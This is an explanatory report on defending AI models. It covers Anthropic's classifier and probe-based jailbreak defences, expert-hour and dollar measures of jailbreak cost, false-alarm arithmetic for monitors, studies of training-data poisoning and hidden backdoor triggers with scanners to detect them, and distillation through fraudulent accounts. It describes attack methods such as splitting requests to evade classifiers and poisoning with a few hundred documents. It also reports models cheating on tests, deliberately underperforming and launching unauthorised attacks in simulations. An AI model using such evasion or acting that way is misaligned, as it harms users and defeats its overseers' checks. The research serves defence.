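The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real novice would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and retrain the classifiers against whatever those users had found. Participants averaged almost 900 chats each during the week, and that much activity on an ordinary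 account would be easy to notice.

### A cheap check followed by a costlier one

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found through further attacks that the two classifiers shared a weakness. One read the question and the other read the answer, but neither read them together. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer text. Others had Claude phrase its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not read the question.

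Disguises like these also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science questions. Under two attacks of this type it scored 49% and 32.3%. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four possible answers. An attacker who wants advanced chemistry may not get much from a model weakened this way. But because the two scores were so far apart, Cunningham and colleagues expected that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

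Their first fix was to replace the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the question. It resisted attacks better but cost 50% more to run. A smaller classifier would have cost less but probably caught fewer attacks, since Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers caught more at the same false positive rate.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided this trade-off by using two classifiers in sequence. A small one checks every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one only uses some extra computing and the user never notices it. But it must not miss attacks, because the larger one checks only the exchanges it flags. If the small classifier flags a share $c_1$ of attacks and the larger one catches a share $c_2$ of those, the system catches a share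 $c_1c_2$ of all attacks. If $c_1$ is 99% and $c_2$ is 95%, that is about 94%.

In the final version, even the small classifier has gone. A model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

$$z_t = w \cdot a_t + b$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A high score means the exchange looks harmful. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion.

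The probe was difficult to train because many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If two exchanges open with the same innocent sentence and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that sentence. The researchers therefore give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also average its scores over 16 tokens in training, because otherwise one odd token could flag a whole answer.

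When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The scores are log-odds, so 0 means a 50% probability of harm. If the probe gives 1 (73%) and the classifier gives −2 (12%), the combined score is −0.35, or 41%. Combining the probe and classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the probe and an external classifier together let fewer attacks through than two external classifiers did, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers.

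From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges in the background. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and would have refused that share if it had been working alone at the same threshold. The second stage cleared all but about one in 110 of the exchanges it received, so the system as a whole would have refused 0.05% of traffic.

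Cunningham and colleagues used paid attackers to test all four designs. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
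| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4, far less than the 23.7% for the practical version of 2025.

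The final design reduces refusals by less than the researchers' comparison of its 0.05% rate with the 0.38% of 2025 suggests. Their updated version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

The evidence for better resistance is even weaker, because it rests on a single flaw. If the final system had been as weak as the original pair, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. If it had been only as good as the design before it, they would have turned up one or none about half the time. These figures assume that the attempts were independent, which they were not, and the designs guarded different Claude models. The final system is probably at least as strong as the others, but showing that it is stronger would take much more testing.

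### Expert hours as a measure of strength

If no defence stops everyone, defences can still be compared by how long they take to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier model, using a publicly known jailbreak that worked on 98% of requests. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a newly invented attack, which worked on 89% of requests.

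The two times measure somewhat different things, because an expert spent the ten minutes finding and applying an existing method, whereas the seven hours went into inventing a new one. If the new method became public, the next attacker might also need only minutes, unless the developer had already fixed the flaw. Increasing the time experts need is therefore most valuable when the developer can find and fix new jailbreaks quickly. The Institute adds that a novice would need far longer than its experts, and that its success rates measure how often the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or a novice could use them.

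By the end of 2025, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, but the time this took varied widely. On one model, it took about five hours for requests about biological misuse and ten minutes for another kind of forbidden request. The time for biological requests differed more than tenfold between two recent models from different companies. The Institute attributes such gaps mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences. It also points out that forbidden subjects with few innocent uses are easier to guard, since a strict filter annoys fewer people.

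The Decoder reports that in a newer test, on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

The hours reported for a bounty are a total for all participants, including those who found nothing, so they don't measure how long an expert would need to find a flaw. The testers of Anthropic's final system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it in total, but the one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find. Skill can also matter more than total effort. In the bounty for the design with a small classifier followed by a large one, 569,000 attempts produced no method that got the model to answer all eight questions.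 But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in that design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Automated tools make hours harder to interpret, because a program can run all night at little cost. The research non-profit FAR.AI therefore measures strength in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a program that combined parts of known jailbreaks into a vast range of attacks and tried them on four models. The researchers estimated what an attacker using the program would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

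An attack that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 in every subject tested cost $58, and one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300 to break. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their program would cost more than $14,000.

That is a lower limit on the cost for one type of attacker, an unskilled person with a tool. On some of the models, an expert who learned from each result increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The models can still be compared with each other, because all four faced the same attacks. The comparison also suggests that a determined person refused by Claude could switch to a weaker model. Claude's classifiers would then protect the public only against whatever Claude can do and the weaker model can't.

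Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities that their existing tools lack, works on many kinds of task, takes little effort to turn into a real attack and is easy to discover. In one of the company's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious when the flaw became public in December 2021, but it would score 0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

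### Where harmless and harmful requests look alike

Cybersecurity is harder for classifiers than chemical weapons because defenders and criminals ask for many of the same things. A company's security staff may want a model to search their own code for flaws, and a criminal would want the same search of someone else's code. The text of the request may not show who is asking.

According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The model was out of public use until Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak, and it returned on 1 July.

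Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 sort requests into four groups. They should block plainly criminal work, such as writing ransomware, and allow ordinary tasks, such as fixing known flaws. The third group is work that professionals do every day but that attackers could use to cause harm, such as breaking into a client's network with permission. Anthropic blocks this too until it can better limit access to people it trusts. The fourth group is lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic would like to allow most of it but still blocks a large fraction.

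The company calls this deliberate overblocking a safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. With a wider margin, the classifiers block more attacks that resemble legitimate work, but also more legitimate work. Moving the threshold can't reduce both missed attacks and mistaken refusals, which takes a better classifier or information from outside the conversation, such as proof of who the user is. Anthropic also relies on access controls, the model's own training and offline monitoring, which examines exchanges afterward.

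### False alarms in a billion exchanges

Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day, and one in a million is an attack. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, the same as the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system. (The other numbers are assumptions.)

There are 1,000 attacks, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags about 500,000 harmless exchanges, for a total of about 500,900 flags, of which one in 557 is real. In general, with a base rate *b*, a share *c* of attacks caught and a false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are real is

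$$\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)f}$$

which here comes to 0.18%. Catching more attacks would hardly change that. A detector that caught all 1,000 would still produce 500 false alarms for each real one. Reducing the false alarms helps much more, but for half the flags to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless exchange in 1.1 million.

How bad this is depends on what happens to a flagged exchange. If the system only blocks it, one harmless exchange in 2,000 is refused unnecessarily, the 900 attacks fail, and nobody has to review anything. Many developers would accept that. But if the developer wants to identify the attackers, people have to read the flagged exchanges. At two minutes each, one day's flags would take more than 2,000 reviewers eight hours.

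A second check can reduce the number of flags. Suppose another detector re-examines the 500,900 flagged exchanges and confirms 90% of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms. About 5,800 flags would remain, and 810 of them, or one in seven, would be real attacks. The second check would also miss 90 real attacks, raising the total missed from 100 to 190. In Anthropic's case, this check would be added to the two stages that already produce the 0.05%.

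The 1% figure in this example is optimistic, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second detector are the ones that most resemble attacks, and it may well make the same errors as the first. If the second detector confirmed 20% of the false alarms, 100,000 would remain and only one flag in about 124 would be real. A second check is therefore most useful when it uses different information from the first. Combining the probe with an external classifier provided such information, and reading a user's earlier exchanges would too.

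Reviewing whole accounts helps because attackers seldom try only once. Suppose the billion exchanges come from 100 million accounts with about ten each, and the 1,000 attacks come from 50 people who make 20 attempts each. Each attacker sets off the detector about 18 times. If false alarms fall on harmless accounts at random, each of those accounts has about a 1.5 in 100 million chance of collecting three or more in a day. Reviewers who open only the accounts with at least three flags would find all 50 attackers and one or two innocent users.

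False alarms are more common among people whose work resembles an attack. Suppose 10,000 of the accounts belong to chemists, and each of their exchanges has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. About 115 of them would reach three flags in a day. Reviewers would then open about 167 accounts, of which 50, or 30%, belong to attackers. That is still a manageable number and a far better proportion than one in 557, but reviewers would need to be able to tell chemists from attackers.

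An attacker can avoid a rule like this by making one attempt from each of 20 accounts, so developers also look for accounts that act together. The attacker can also develop the jailbreak on a different model, then use a version that works the first time. The AI Security Institute's February 2026 work on automated jailbreaks is also relevant to monitoring across many exchanges.

### Attacks that raise no alarm

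These calculations assumed that the detector catches 90% of attacks. Developers can estimate this rate with test attacks, but the estimate is less reliable if those attacks don't closely resemble real ones. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (AI Security Institute, 2026), one monitor that checks AI agents' actions missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them.

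If the miss rate of the detector in the billion-exchange example were equally uncertain, the detector might be missing two attacks a day or 230. Its operators could not tell which from the number of flags. It would raise about 500,998 flags a day if it missed two attacks and about 500,770 if it missed 230, a difference far too small to notice amid normal changes in traffic.

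## Poisoned training data across model sizes

Anthropic's classifiers check what passes between a user and a finished model, but an attacker can plant text in the training data before there is a model to test. Anthropic points out that this data includes personal websites and blogs, so anyone who publishes online may end up contributing to a model. Larger models usually learn from more text, so attackers have more places to plant something and developers have more to check.

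Most planted text never reaches a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted as public comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the text in large training sets, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planting text on stored copies of such pages. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters that remove junk. Together, these figures imply that about 0.13% of web pages could carry a stranger's comment into a training set. By comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training collection.

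Earlier researchers mostly assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need to supply more poisoned text to reach the same share.

### The 2025 poisoning study

Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model learned from about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to use computing power efficiently.

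The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to see whether more clean text weakens the effect of the poisoned documents when model size stays the same. They trained three models for each of the 24 resulting combinations.

The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever it met a certain trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour because it does little harm and they could measure it while training was still going on. Their measure was perplexity. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th of the *N* tokens in its output, the perplexity is

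$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of text, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

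The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length would make up the 0.1% share that earlier work assumed.

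| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The study tested only three document counts, so it can't establish an exact threshold for each model size. But the researchers also tracked the models during training. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after training on roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest did so after little more than 100, so the larger models may have needed slightly fewer. By the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, perplexity had risen by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest. With 500 documents, the results for all four sizes overlapped.

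Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by clean text. Dilution seems to have been weak in any case, since halving or doubling the clean text made little difference to how many poisoned documents were needed to poison the smaller models. The amount of clean data also made little difference when the researchers retrained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to plant a different behaviour, answering in German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make this work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

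Larger models therefore don't seem harder to poison, at least for simple behaviours. Anthropic argues that this helps attackers less than it might appear, because their main difficulty is getting text into a training set. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the final data. They think automated posting could do this, but a campaign of that size would give website owners and developers many chances to notice it.

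### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so it may be very unlikely to show the planted behaviour on any prompt in a test set but almost certain to show it on a prompt that nobody thought to include.

Testers have almost no chance of guessing a trigger that is an arbitrary string. Many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are at least $32{,}000^5$, or about 3 × 10²², strings of five tokens. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about a billion years. A trigger can also be a situation or a topic.

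The trading firm Jane Street hid backdoors in three language models and invited the public to find them. According to tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, one model was triggered by a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle played on a grid, drawn in letters and dots, and would then work out the next position. No list of harmful requests would include such a prompt. tushard did not find the official triggers, but did find changes in behaviour that may have been false positives. Jane Street reported several false positives, including a model that unexpectedly wrote German. Contestants had the complete weights and could query the models automatically, but zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, reports that sending a wide variety of prompts did not work.

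Tests of general ability also miss backdoors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of models that later became agents. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On a separate set of ordinary requests, the finished agents never showed the planted behaviour.

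### Searching without the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that testers can use without knowing the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scanner relies partly on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. When a tester gives such a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, the model often reproduces whole examples, including the trigger.

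The scanner collects 510 such outputs, picks out strings that keep recurring and places each candidate in front of ordinary questions. It then looks for changes inside the model. A poisoned model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the trigger also narrows the range of likely answers. The scanner measures that range by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

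$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, *H* is 6.9. If one token has a 99% probability and the other 999 share the rest, *H* is about 0.1. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs and by how unlikely the model's usual answer has become. It then tries the top ten and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The search is easier because backdoors don't always need their exact trigger. Part of it is often enough, and in one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off a backdoor. The trigger for Jane Street's small practice model was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi.

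Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence after the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. Detection rates showed no clear trend with size. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 21%. At that rate, scanning thousands of clean downloaded models could produce hundreds of false alarms.

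The researchers had poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves by retraining finished models, so the tests provide little evidence about backdoors that come from a few hundred web pages among billions. For the models that wrote insecure code, the last step counted security flaws in the code, so the scanner was given some information about what kind of harm to look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response and may miss other types of backdoor. An attacker could also train a model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, which would remove some of the imprecision that the search relies on.

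Memorisation may not be dependable either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of it in their own backdoored model. Their method instead trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for the largest differences in activations.

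The researchers planted one backdoor that made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On one measure, prompts containing the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Prompts close to the trigger scored only 3.7 standard deviations above it, but that may still be enough to lead an investigator to the right topic. The method also detected models that deliberately underperformed or cheated on coding tasks. However, the researchers had added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. Without them, an investigator would have fewer clues.

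Detection depends heavily on what the tester already knows. When researchers know the trigger, as in *LLM Forensics* (2026), they can use a model's internal features to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of working out the trigger knowing only the planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

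### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish before training their models to act as assistants, and that later training might remove a backdoor. In one of their smaller experiments, they taught Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. They meant this second round of training as a stand-in for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. But it targeted the planted behaviour directly, which a developer can't do without knowing what an attacker has planted.

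However, in a 2024 Anthropic experiment, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, especially in larger models. The researchers had planted the backdoors by retraining finished models, so it remained unclear whether backdoors learned from web text would last as well.

Hu and colleagues answered that for small models in October 2026. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The planted behaviour was far more serious than gibberish, because the agent would run an attacker's program on its user's computer. All three models then went through three more stages of training on clean data. With the more effective of two types of trigger, the attack still succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the other trigger, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and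 10.5%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of 32 tries at a prompt, so the rates for a single try are lower.

Because every model in this experiment was trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, the differences must come from size or from something that grows with it. Hu and colleagues think larger models may better retain a rare association through later training.

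The researchers used much more poison than the 2025 study, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000. They also tried a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 2025 amount. At that rate, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model still worked some of the time. That result comes from single training runs, but it weakens the objection that a few hundred documents can plant only trivial behaviour.

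Graf and colleagues found the opposite relation with size. They planted a preference for one company over a rival, with no trigger, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on clean examples left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters. The results may differ because a general preference affects many ordinary answers, which gives later training more chances to change it, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. But this is a guess, because the two studies also used different model sizes, data and training methods.

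Attackers can plant more complicated behaviour if they control the retraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models learned to leak a user's stored information in response to triggers, which worked more than 94% of the time. But the researchers used 2,500 generated examples for every trigger. The paper presents the result as evidence that such attacks are feasible, not that they are common.

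None of these experiments used a model close to the size of the leading ones. Jane Street's three large models had 671 billion parameters each, about 52 times as many as the largest in the 2025 study. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed will stay constant for larger models. Testing this would be very expensive, because the computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model 52 times as large takes about 2,700 times as much computing to train.

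### Size and resistance to other attacks

Size alone is a poor predictor of how well a finished model resists attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) ran an automated attack on two families of open-weight models and found that the larger ones sometimes resisted better, depending on the task. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined three reward models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Reward models score other models' answers during training. One type of attack succeeded more often as size increased, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. The researchers knew of no effort to train any of the three to resist attacks.

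In the 2024 study, larger models needed fewer examples of attacks to learn to resist them, and they often coped better with unfamiliar attacks, but each example took more computing. If attacker and defender both doubled their computing, the attacker still gained, but by less as the models got larger.

Together with the poisoning results, this suggests that larger models learn more quickly from a small number of examples, whether an attacker is planting a backdoor or a developer is teaching the model to resist attacks. This would also help explain why the agent competitions found so little connection between capability and robustness, since companies differ in how much resistance training they do.

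### What a larger model adds to the work of testing

The cost of each test does follow from size. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning study costs about 22 times as much to question as the smallest one. On a fixed budget, testers of a model ten times as large can run only a tenth as many prompts. By the rule of three, a clean result then gives an upper bound ten times as high. If the budget pays for 300,000 prompts on the smaller model, the bound is 0.001%. On the larger one it is 0.01%. (Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token, which reduces the difference.)

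Size also limits who can test the models. At one byte per parameter, each of Jane Street's large models takes up 671 gigabytes of memory, while its 7-billion-parameter practice model takes up 7. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* says the average user could not run one of the large models at full precision. It reports no progress from prompts and activations, but says other methods that use the models' internals cracked some of them. Outsiders without access to large computers therefore have to rely on whatever queries the owner allows.

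New abilities require different kinds of tests. These abilities often come with size, but better training or tools can also give a small model an ability that larger ones lack. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute updated its methods for testing whether a model would sabotage research on AI safety, which makes sense only for models able to do such research. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out more unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the shared components that other programs depend on) than the company's earlier models. It had also found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability, so testers now have to check how a model got its score before relying on it.

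## Copying models through thousands of accounts

A capable model's answers are useful for training other models. Toner (2026) testified to a US Senate committee that the amount of good training data strongly affects how advanced a model becomes, so researchers look for ways to generate it automatically. One way is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. If $q_t$ is the probability that the student gives to token *t* of a teacher's answer, training reduces the penalty

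$$-\sum_t \ln q_t$$

The penalty for a single token falls from 2.3 to 0.7 when the probability the student assigns to it rises from 10% to 50%. A company that distils its own model can also train the student on all the probabilities the teacher computed. Outsiders usually get only the finished text, which contains less information per answer, so they need to collect more answers.

Companies routinely distil their own models, so they need to define when distillation counts as an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. The definition in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also requires that the campaign be covert and on an industrial scale.

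Authorized and unauthorized copying use the same training but differ in the contract and in how the copier got access. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese laboratory breaks its rules by using Claude at all. It is less clear whether this also breaks the law. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), it is an open question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. Prosecutors might find it easier to bring charges over the false credentials.

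### Anthropic's February 2026 account

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months the average would be about seven a day, which is what an ordinary office worker might send. Participants in Anthropic's public jailbreak test averaged almost 900 chats each in one week.

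Some accounts were much busier than the average. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so even if it had 900, they averaged nearly 3,800 exchanges each. But a business that has built a product on Claude may send that many in an hour, so high volume alone doesn't identify a copier.

The prompts did not look suspicious either. Anthropic's example, modelled on the prompts it saw, asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers must have written similar prompts. Nothing in the question or the answer is dangerous, so the classifiers that guard Claude against weapons requests would have nothing to flag.

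The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to people who can't buy it directly. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It spread requests across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, and it mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

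### Connecting the accounts

Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, the clearest of which is repetition. Suppose 300 accounts each send 100 variations of the data-analyst prompt. A limit of 1,000 requests per account would catch none of them, but a search for similar prompts across all accounts would find 30,000 requests with the same structure. The accounts used for copying also focused on a few abilities that are especially useful for training, such as writing code and using tools, while ordinary customers tend to ask about many things.

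DeepSeek's accounts also had identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic thinks the operators were spreading the load across accounts, partly to get more answers per hour and partly to avoid detection. If so, their attempt to avoid detection also created shared patterns that made the accounts easier to link. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used several types of account and several routes to Claude.

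To identify who ran the accounts, Anthropic compared their internet addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata, such as where each request came from and what software sent it. Anthropic says it used the metadata to trace accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

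No single signal would be enough to link accounts reliably on a large service. A service with *n* accounts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of accounts, which for 100 million accounts is about 5 × 10¹⁵. If a signal such as matching timing linked two unrelated accounts by chance only once in a million pairs, it would still link about five billion innocent pairs. Requiring two such signals, if they were independent, would leave about 5,000 innocent pairs, and requiring three would probably leave none.

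In practice, the signals that link accounts are not independent. Employees of one company may share a payment card, an office network, working hours and a standard prompt. Students doing the same homework in the same building could match in most of these ways too. A developer is less likely to mistake such groups for a copying operation if it checks whether the account details are consistent, for instance whether accounts that share a card also claim to belong to the same company.

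### The campaign caught while it was running

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the campaign from data collection to the model's launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic also found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's published product plans.

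The quick switch suggests an organised operation that could change its target centrally, because thousands of unrelated customers would have moved over more gradually. A company also can't protect a new model by studying its users for a few weeks, because the copying may start on the first day.

MiniMax's gains are harder to establish. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, used 20 billion tokens in a comparable stage of training. By that standard, the two companies had enough to make a real difference. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded at most about 4 billion tokens, making its campaign the smallest of the three, although DeepSeek is the best-known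 company.

The volume of copied answers is a crude measure of how much they help the student model. Interconnects notes that a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, and that fitting them into an existing training process takes skill. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, and a grade can be useful for training even though it is only a few tokens long.

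### The September reports

According to ASIS International, the White House alleged in an April memo that Chinese campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

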